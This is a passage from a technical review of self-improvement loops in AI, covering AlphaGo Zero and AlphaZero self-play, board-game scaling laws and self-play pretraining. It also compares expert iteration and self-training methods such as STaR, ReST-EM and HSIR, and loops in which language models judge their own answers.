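The original AlphaGo did start from a base model. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from games people had played online. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. They then used RL to improve a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

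The finished program combined its networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The search worked better when the human-trained network supplied the candidate moves, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected that people pick a varied set of promising moves while RL concentrates on a single best one. This resembles the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, where RL helped pass@1 much more than pass@16.

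For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games. A single network with random starting parameters took in a position and gave a probability for each move, plus an estimate $v$ of who would win. Before each move in a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. In each one it worked its way down a tree of positions, choosing the move $a$ in position $s$ with the highest value of

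$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates $Q$ for each move along the path.

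Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1, but the positions after B turn out to be better, and B collects 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. (These numbers are invented.) Training then pushes the network's probability for B toward 0.75. When the game ends, training also pushes the network's estimate for each position toward the actual result $z$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

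$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$ and $p_a$ is the network's. This is expert iteration with the search as the expert. At first the network's evaluations are noise, and the useful information comes from finished games, which the program scores by the rules. As the evaluations improve, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

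The search stayed far ahead of the network it was teaching. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone had only 3,055. (Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.)

### What the human games were worth

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting both the moves and the winners of professional games, so, as with pretraining loss, better prediction did not bring better performance.

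This experiment tests the loop alone and human games alone, which are only two of the four combinations needed to separate their effects. AlphaGo Master comes closest to a loop with a human start, because it used the same learning algorithm and network design but first learned from human moves.

| Program | Start | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
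| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero beat Master, which had started from human games, 89–11. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, is even weaker evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs' networks also differed in design. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. The results show that human games were unnecessary, but they are weak evidence that human games did any harm.

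The same approach worked for other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a version called AlphaZero separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours, and later lost none of 100 games against it. The self-play loop replaced human data but needed a great deal of compute, even for those four hours. Training used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, and the full chess run used 44 million games.

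### The price of starting from nothing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how the compute needed to learn from a random start grows with the difficulty of the game. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the network's depth and width and the length of training. Snapshots of these models played about 700 million matches against one another. Jones set the top of the rating scale with a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

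On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute added 500 Elo points. Doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the weaker player.

Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed to improve on random play by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 therefore multiplied the first amount by about 4,100 and the second by about 118,000. A base model that already played a little better than random would presumably skip the initial stretch where more compute brings no improvement, though Jones didn't test one.

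Jones also measured how far a larger search during play could replace training. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in search compute with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position. So a program that needed 480 simulations per move would need about 32 after ten times as much training. The extra training uses nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the compute used in play, so it reduces total compute only if play would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute.

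Network size matters too. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They gave each player a strength $\gamma$, defined so that player $i$'s expected score against player $j$ is $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. For networks with $N$ parameters and ample training, and for the best-sized networks at training compute $C$, they found

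$$\gamma\propto N^{0.88}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma\propto C^{0.55}$$

The exponents were nearly identical in the two games. By these laws, a network with ten times the parameters should score about 88% against the smaller one, and ten times the compute should give about 78%. Jones's slope for Hex implies about 95% for the same increase in compute. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the difference, but suggested that the type of game or the network design may be responsible.

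Together, the two laws imply that the best network size grows with compute as about $C^{0.62}$. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes to longer training. On a fixed budget, it was best to stop training well before the network's performance levelled off. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. If the law carried over to Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have been up to 100 times too small for their training compute, though those games are much larger and the networks had a different design.

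Larger networks don't always play better, however. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in checkers and Oware, a seed-sowing game, first rose with network size and then fell. Many lines of play in these games converge on a small set of endings, so self-play produced a poor mixture of data, with unusually many late positions. The largest networks became better at evaluating those positions but worse at evaluating early ones, which mattered more.

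### Why a random start worked

Some investors are betting that this approach can work well beyond games. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the startup, valued at $5 billion, wants to use the same methods to build superintelligence. It was co-founded by David Silver, the lead author of the three DeepMind papers. But board games have several features that many language tasks lack.

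Go has exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero's search could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. A proof checker or a program interpreter gives a language model something similar, but there are no exact rules for predicting how a patient will respond to advice or how an experiment will turn out.

Every game also has a definite result, even when both players move at random. Silver and colleagues capped games at 722 moves and trained with a scoring system that works for any final position, because the scoring systems people usually use can fail when play stops early. Mathematics problems with an answer key also have definite results, unlike essays and business plans.

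Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the quality of the games rises as the system improves. Two copies of the same player each win about half the time, whether they are beginners or experts, so each result carries close to the maximum of one bit of information. A fixed set of exam questions is too hard for an untrained model and too easy for a very strong one. Later systems such as Absolute Zero try to keep the difficulty right by having a language model write its own problems, but they start from a pretrained model.

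Finally, board games have few legal moves at each turn, typically about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, according to Silver and colleagues. The full game is still far too large to search exhaustively, but any legal move continues a real game. A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, and most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If it chose uniformly at random, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ tries. Pretraining makes most of those tokens very unlikely, which is a large part of why a language model's self-improvement loop finds correct answers to reinforce.

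### Self-play as a form of pretraining

Pretraining might still be possible without human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with two small networks, a generator and a learner, that both started from random parameters. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict each next byte of their output. The language has some of the conveniences of a board game, because its rules are exact and every string of instructions is a valid program.

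There is no winner, so the generator needs another kind of reward. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest of all and teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward program $i$ at round $e$ by

$$r_i=\left|\left\langle\nabla_\theta L(y_i;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

The first part is the gradient of the learner's loss $L$ on the program's output $y_i$, which shows how training on that output would change the learner. The second is the change in the learner's parameters $\theta$ since the halfway point of training so far, with $P_e$ rescaling each parameter. The reward is high when the two align. Output that the learner has already learned gives almost no gradient, and random bytes should change the learner in directions unrelated to its past progress.

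Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data without any further training. Its loss fell predictably with self-play compute $C$ on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, following

$$L(C)=E+AC^{-\alpha}$$

For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor $E$. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from about 0.05 to 0.10. Self-play has a higher exponent but also a higher floor, so it would not necessarily eventually overtake ordinary pretraining.

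Drawing programs at random from a fixed distribution over the same language gave much slower progress. By round 512, the generator had produced programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million random programs. The reward explains only part of this advantage. With 1-million-parameter models, the loss on web text was 7.75 bits per byte with random programs, 5.34 with the full method, and 5.96 when Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among programs. The shuffled version therefore kept about three-quarters of the improvement. The full method also reuses and mutates earlier programs, which may account for some of the improvement that the reward doesn't explain.

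The training was "zero data", but Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rates, batch size and another setting by checking the loss on web text and human DNA. The results on images, music and speech are therefore a cleaner test of transfer. On text and code, training on sequences from randomly generated grammars, which have a little hand-designed structure, worked better than self-play, which searches adaptively over all programs.

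In absolute terms, the learner is a very poor model of language. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes scores 8 bits per byte, and ordinary pretrained language models, which are far larger, reach about 1 bit or less. The learner scores 5.34 bits, which is worse than a predictor based only on how often each character occurs in English. It was never trained on English, and it can't learn English vocabulary from self-generated programs.

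Self-play may be more useful as a head start for ordinary pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues took a 24-million-parameter learner trained by self-play and pretrained it on natural data. It needed 28% fewer tokens to converge on images and 35% fewer on audio than a randomly initialized model, not counting the compute spent on self-play. It also learned faster on text. By the end of training, the gap in loss between the two models had narrowed considerably.

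## Self-training and expert iteration with an outside check

Outside board games, a self-improvement loop usually starts from a model that already has some skill, and human labels, an answer key or a proof checker replace the game's rules as the outside check. Researchers can therefore compare the effect of improving the base model with the effect of adding the loop, which the Go experiments never quite did. A 2020 study of image recognition made this comparison more completely than most of the later language-model work.

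### Pretraining against self-training on the same images

In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues trained a model to find objects in photographs. They had 118,000 images from the COCO dataset, in which people had marked where each object is, and 1.2 million from ImageNet, in which people had only named what each picture shows. Researchers usually use ImageNet for pretraining, in which the model learns to name pictures before it trains on COCO.

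Self-training does not use the ImageNet labels. A teacher model trains on COCO, labels objects in the ImageNet images, and keeps the labels it gives a confidence of at least 0.5. A student model then trains on the human labels from COCO and the teacher's labels together. Nobody checks the teacher's labels one by one, so the outside information comes from the human labels.

The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, before and after self-training.

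| Starting parameters | 20% of COCO labels | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.7 → 34.1 | 39.6 → 41.4 | 44.3 → 45.6 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 33.3 → 36.0 | 38.8 → 40.5 | 43.3 → 44.6 |
| Better pretrained model | 35.9 → 37.2 | 39.9 → 41.5 | 43.8 → 44.6 |

With a fifth of the labels, ordinary pretraining alone added 2.6 points, self-training alone added 3.4, and the two together added 5.3, so their gains overlapped slightly. With all the labels, pretraining made the model 1 point worse, while self-training still added 1.3. These runs used heavily distorted training images to add variety. When the runs used only simple flips and crops, pretraining added 0.3 points even with all the labels.

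Zoph and colleagues suspect that pretraining did badly because it trained the network on a different task. A network can classify an image without representing where the objects are, but COCO requires locating them. The teacher's labels are for the COCO task itself, though some may be wrong.

With a fifth of the labels, self-training accounts for 58% of the combined gain over a random start when the base is the ordinary pretrained model, and 36% when it is the better one. These shares are averaged over the two orders in which pretraining and self-training can be added. However, the better model was itself produced by self-training on 300 million extra unlabelled images, so some of the gain credited to the base came from that earlier self-training.

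Pretraining also mattered far more when labels were very scarce. On PASCAL, a task of assigning every pixel to an object, Zoph and colleagues had only about 1,500 labelled images. Their model scored 41.5% without a good pretrained start and at least 85% with one. Self-training then added about 1.5 points.

Language models are closer to the PASCAL case. An untrained one would produce almost no correct answers to learn from, so the language-model studies all start from pretrained models and can only compare better ones with worse ones.

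### Early loops for reasoning

The loop in *STaR*, the 2022 paper that taught a model to add by training on its own reasoning, works like this:

1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each problem, and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the reasoning if the answer matches the key.
3. For each failed problem, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new reasoning if it reaches that answer, but leave the hint out of the training example.
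4. Fine-tune the original base model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

The hints let hard problems into the training data, at the risk of teaching faulty reasoning.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Zelikman and colleagues raised the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to 72.5% with a self-training loop. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the same test, scored 73.0%. The loop appears to have made up for the difference in size, though only against a larger model that had no loop of its own. GPT-J scored 12.5 points lower when the researchers fine-tuned it to answer without reasoning, so the training method mattered a great deal on this test.

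The loop needed a model with some initial skill. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't bootstrap itself even on arithmetic, and Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round only works if the base model already does better than chance when shown a few examples. The smallest model they got to work was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, but later loops succeeded with models of around 1 billion parameters that had first been trained on worked solutions.

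Two 2023 studies had conflicting results on which models gain most. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues ran one round of expert iteration, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning, on GSM8K with models of several sizes. They found that weaker models gained more, and that pretraining loss predicted a model's accuracy better than its parameter count did.

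Singh and colleagues saw the opposite with their loop, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models, where the larger models gained more. The tasks probably explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used grade-school word problems, while Singh and colleagues used competition mathematics and programming, where a weak model finds fewer correct solutions to learn from. Liu and colleagues found the same dependence on difficulty.

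ReST-EM also improved the models more than training on human-written solutions did, but its gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since each round reused the same 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems.

### Changing the procedure on the same base

If the details of the loop matter a lot, changing them while keeping the base model fixed should change the result. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that limits how far each update can move the model. They ran each method on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with and without prior SFT on GSM8K solutions. In expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem per round. With PPO, the model received a simple reward for a correct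 final answer.

| Starting model | GSM8K before (%) | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no SFT | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 13B, no SFT | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| 7B, after SFT | 41 | 48 | 44 |
| 13B, after SFT | 48 | 53 | 51 |

The choice of algorithm changed the final score by 1 to 4 points, but doing SFT first changed it by 10 to 17. Without SFT, neither loop brought a model up to the score it got from SFT alone. The loops added far more points to models without SFT, but part of the jump from 3% or 5% may come from learning to write answers in the expected format.

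The choice of algorithm sometimes matters. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration without SFT reached 58% and 69% for the two model sizes, against 44% and 51% for PPO. Elaborate rewards didn't help much on either task. Havrilla and colleagues found that giving credit for correct intermediate steps did not improve final accuracy. They concluded that, whatever the algorithm, the models mostly drew on what they had learned in pretraining and explored little beyond it.

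The benefit might also come from the extra attempts rather than from the training. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* with a 774-million-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In each round, the model searched for proofs of about 25,000 statements from Lean's main library. The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model on all the distinct proof steps found so far and the library's human proofs. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out statements that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

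For comparison, they ran a version that kept searching for proofs of the held-out statements but never retrained. The full loop also spends compute on retraining and on the 25,000 training statements, so they estimated how the search-only version would do with that compute added. The full loop still improved faster. The estimate was extrapolated from a fitted curve, not measured in a separate run, so its exact value is uncertain.

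Extra search still helped considerably. With 64 attempts per statement, the starting model proved 72.0%, well above the final model's score with one attempt. The final model proved 75.8% with 64 attempts, so the loop's advantage shrank from 6.3 points to 3.8 as the number of attempts grew.

A test on artificial inequalities gives better evidence that training can do something search can't. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and supplied proofs only for 100 additional easy ones. The training loop eventually proved six of the 800 statements at the hardest level, while search alone proved none. Six is few, but the model had no proofs at that level to copy and must have worked up to them through easier problems.

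In a brief experiment with model size, larger models proved more theorems per attempt, but for the same amount of compute, making more attempts with a smaller model often worked better. So a weaker base model can outperform a better one on a fixed compute budget if the better one takes much more compute to sample from.

A tool can also substitute for expert iteration. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) connected a 700-million-parameter model to an automated prover that searches a large library for relevant facts. In one attempt at each problem, it proved 29.9% of the competition problems in the miniF2F test set. The model trained by Polu and colleagues had proved 29.6% after expert iteration with extra exercises, up from 25.9%. Thor needed much less compute, but it worked in a different proof language, Isabelle, so the comparison isn't exact.

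In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used expert iteration to move a 7-billion-parameter prover from olympiad mathematics to optimisation, the study of finding the best value of a function. Fine-tuning directly on formalised textbook proofs made the prover worse. They think it learned to write valid steps that didn't advance the proof, because the textbooks' style differed from the one it had learned to search in.

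In their loop, the prover instead searched for its own proofs of library theorems and of about 7,000 translated problems, alongside the textbook material. After two rounds, it solved 28.75% of 400 test problems with one attempt per problem, up from 13.25%, and 50% with 32 attempts, up from 32%. Some of that gain must come from the new mathematics in the training data. But the failed attempt at ordinary fine-tuning suggests that a model can learn more easily from solutions it finds itself than from equally correct ones from elsewhere.

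### Gains from round to round

In *OptProver*, the first round brought the largest gain, and later rounds brought less. Other studies give a similar picture, including Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, who ran several loops on the same models. The studies differ in whether they changed the starting model:

| Study | Starting models | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and colleagues | Same network, three starts | One round only |
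| Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J; GPT-2 failed | 16 rounds on arithmetic |
| Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2 models of different sizes | Gains shrank after a couple of rounds |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Two sizes, with and without SFT | Levelled off after two rounds with SFT, four or five without |
| Polu and colleagues | One | Still improving after eight |
| Li and colleagues | One | Largest gain in the first round |
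| Zhong and colleagues | Three sizes, several kinds of early training | Largest gain in the first round; some loops later got worse |

A loop that runs for longer doesn't necessarily end with a higher score. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model without SFT had more to learn from easy problems, so it kept improving for two or three more rounds than the one with SFT, but it finished 17 points lower.

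The Lean proofs are a partial exception to the early plateau, perhaps because the loop had 25,000 statements of widely varying difficulty to work on. Even there, improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of rounds produced about the same gain. On that pattern, the first retraining would add around 2 points and the eighth around 0.3.

Zhong and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between loops. They took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and first fine-tuned each on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They then ran three rounds on GSM8K and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Besides STaR (in a version without hints) and ReST-EM, they tested their own method, HSIR, which collects more solutions to hard problems and removes repetitive ones. These are the average accuracies over the three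 models and two tasks:

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

HSIR's lead comes from the first round. In the next two, it gained 2.2 points and ReST-EM gained 2.6. The evidence that HSIR keeps improving for longer is a separate five-round test, in which STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell while HSIR kept rising by shrinking amounts. That test used only the smallest model and only MedQA, so it is too narrow to show that rebalancing the data generally prevents a decline.

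### Why the gains shrink

Easy problems come to dominate the training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. With ten samples per problem, it produces on average nine correct solutions to each easy problem and one for every two hard problems. If the two kinds are equally common, about 95% of the training examples come from easy problems, which the model could already solve most of the time.

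Zhong and colleagues found this imbalance in their own data, but some imbalance was inevitable because they measured difficulty by how rarely the model succeeded. They suggest that overfitting to such problems may explain the later decline of STaR and ReST-EM.

The hardest problems contribute nothing to the training data. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 MedQA training questions. In the Lean experiment, the model proved 67.8% of the training statements in the first round and 76.0% by the end, so almost a quarter never entered the data as new proofs. Liu and colleagues' theory also predicts a plateau when the supply of problems is limited.

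A lack of variety in the solutions is another likely cause, though the evidence is clearer for SFT than for the loops themselves. Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smaller Llama model for twice as long as another. The copy trained longer was more accurate (41% vs. 36%) but wrote fewer distinct correct solutions per problem in 96 tries (2.9 vs. 3.7). PPO then brought the two copies to 44% and 43%, nearly erasing the difference in accuracy, while the copy with less SFT kept a small advantage in pass@96 (80% vs. 77%).

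Loops can preserve variety by generating new solutions, and expert iteration in that study raised both pass@96 and accuracy. STaR is more likely to lose variety because it keeps at most one solution per problem. In the Qwen experiments, STaR had about 5,700 training examples in its first round, compared with 44,700 for ReST-EM.

HSIR fills in hard problems missing from the training data by reusing failed solutions. Sometimes a model reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning, then switches to a wrong one. HSIR cuts the reasoning off where the right answer first appears, prompts the model for a final answer, and keeps the result if it is correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% on MedQA after one round of ReST-EM. Adding this step raised the score to 44.5%, removing repetitive solutions instead raised it to 42.7%, and doing both raised it to 45.3%. On GSM8K, the two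 changes together added only 2 points, and removing repetitive solutions helped more than reusing failed ones.

This remedy can turn poor arguments into training examples, especially on multiple-choice questions. A rambling answer to a question with four options may mention the correct one by luck, and cutting it off there makes it look like a correct solution. The ordinary loops can also keep lucky guesses, though the problem is milder. A model guessing at random would get at least one of ten attempts right on 94% of four-option questions. An answer key is therefore a much weaker check on MedQA than on GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare, and this may partly explain why STaR did so poorly on the medical questions. A proof checker avoids the problem because it checks every step.

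### The same loop on better and worse starts

Zhong and colleagues ran identical loops on models of three sizes, so their results show whether a loop can make up for a smaller base model. The table gives accuracy at the start and after three rounds for ReST-EM and for the strongest version of HSIR, which trains the model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones.

| Model | MedQA: start | ReST-EM | HSIR | GSM8K: start | ReST-EM | HSIR |
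|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.1 | 45.5 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| 3B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 60.6 | 77.2 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| 7B | 62.5 | 65.3 | 70.5 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 92.5 |

With ReST-EM, the smallest model still scored below the 3-billion-parameter model's starting score. With HSIR, it beat that score by about 2 points on MedQA and 1 on GSM8K. The middle model beat the largest model's starting score on GSM8K with either loop, but neither loop was enough on MedQA. Three rounds therefore improved scores roughly as much as doubling the model's size, and a better procedure sometimes determined whether the smaller model caught up. When every model got the same loop, the larger one always stayed ahead.

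The smallest model gained the most points from HSIR on both tasks. On GSM8K, however, HSIR removed a larger share of the larger models' mistakes (45% and 53%) than of the smallest model's (39%).

Size isn't the only way to vary the start. The researchers also kept the 3-billion-parameter model and changed who wrote the 1,000 solutions it learned from before the loop. They then ran one round of HSIR, in its simpler version without preference tuning, on MedQA:

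| Author of the first 1,000 solutions | Before the loop | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| The 3B model itself, prompted with three DeepSeek-R1 examples | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| The 1.5B model, after its own training on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 42.5 | 48.0 |

The model trained on its own solutions started with almost the same accuracy as the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's, but the loop added only 1.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the DeepSeek-R1 version. Starting accuracy was a poor predictor of the loop's gains. The stronger teachers' solutions may have introduced ways of reasoning that the model rarely used at first but that the loop could then reinforce. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it covers one model and one task.

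Training on more of the teacher's solutions raised the final score but reduced the gain from self-training. When the same model was first trained on all of the roughly 9,300 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, it started at 58.7%, and one round of ReST-EM added 3.1 points. Starting from 1,000 solutions, one round had added 6.2 points but reached only 55.2%. Three rounds brought that model to 56.5%, still below the 58.7% reached with the full set before any self-training.

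## Loops in which the model judges itself or writes its own tasks

All the language-model loops in the last section used an answer key or a proof checker to decide which outputs to keep. Without one, the base model has to judge its own answers. A weak model produces fewer good answers and is also worse at picking them out.

Majority voting shows how much a model's initial accuracy can matter when it trains on its own answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model samples 31 solutions. If each solution is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time, but at 40% the majority is right only about 13% of the time. Training on the majority answer would therefore improve a model that starts at 60% and harm one that starts at 40%.

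### Voting on the answers

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early success with voting, using Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The team sampled 32 solutions to each training question from the model, found the most common final answer, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it. They used human-written questions but no answer key. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, and three other tasks improved by 4 to 5 points.

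Both GSM8K figures use voting at test time. Before any training, voting raised PaLM's score by 17.9 points, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and training added another 7.7. After training, a single solution was about as accurate as voting had been before training, which saves a lot of computation.

The method worked because PaLM's majorities were mostly right. An answer was more likely to be correct when more solutions agreed on it, and wrong majorities tended to be narrow, so they added fewer solutions to the training data. Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that this limits it to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice. For an essay, the model has to grade its own work.

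### When a model's own judgment helps

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap so that one model can also judge another's answers. If $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of a generator $f$, and $w(\hat u_g)$ is the weight an answer gets from a verifier $g$'s score (such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it), the gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

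The experiments used base models from three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged them by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", by a written assessment with a score, or by a knockout tournament between answers.

Song and colleagues separated generation from verification by using different models for each. A larger verifier increased the gap, but a larger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. Upgrading the base model in a self-improvement loop improves both the generator and the verifier, which may be why the absolute gap showed no clear trend with pretraining compute. The relative gap did grow with compute for some methods, and the researchers conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute, with a different slope for each model family.

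The smallest models mostly gained nothing. Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama 2 with 7 billion, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method, even though they got some answers right.

Larger models didn't gain more from filtering on trivia. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% of factual questions correctly and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 14%, but filtering changed each score by less than a point. A model that lacks a fact can't check answers that depend on it. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 9% to 26% but didn't help the models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, even though checking a finished grid is easy in principle.

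A larger base model, however, didn't keep the loop going longer. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

### The model's labels against true labels

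Running the same loop with correct labels helps show how much a model loses by grading itself. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 models, already tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote several solutions and judged each one several times. Training then made the solutions it had consistently accepted more likely than those it had consistently rejected. In a multi-turn version, the model revised its rejected solutions in response to its own feedback, and training favoured a revision it accepted over the version it had rejected. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

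| Model | Before (%) | Own labels, one round | Own labels with revision | True labels, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With the better method, the 12B model got 87% of the gain that true labels provided, the 4B model 72%, and the 1B model 13%. The 13% is generous because it relies on the best result (8.4%) from four cut-offs for accepting a solution, and the other three made the 1B model worse. After one round, the 12B model came close to the untrained 27B model.

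More training helped the 4B model, but its own labels still limited it. It reached 44.1% after three rounds, and 44.8% when it moved on to puzzles with four or five people after the first round. With true labels in both stages, this easy-to-hard version reached 53.3%. The model's own labels were good enough for the easy puzzles but not for the harder ones, where it had the most to learn. The model still reached 53.3% when only the harder puzzles had true labels, but at most 48.0% when only the easy ones did.

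Results on logic puzzles may also overstate how well the method works on other problems. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on a broad collection of reasoning problems, it gained 1.6 points on a set of MATH problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on GSM8K. They think the model couldn't reliably distinguish sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

### Self-written tasks with a real check

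A model can write its own problems and still have an outside check if a computer can work out the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python then checks the solution. The system runs each new program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program with random output has no fixed answer.

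The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$ on the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

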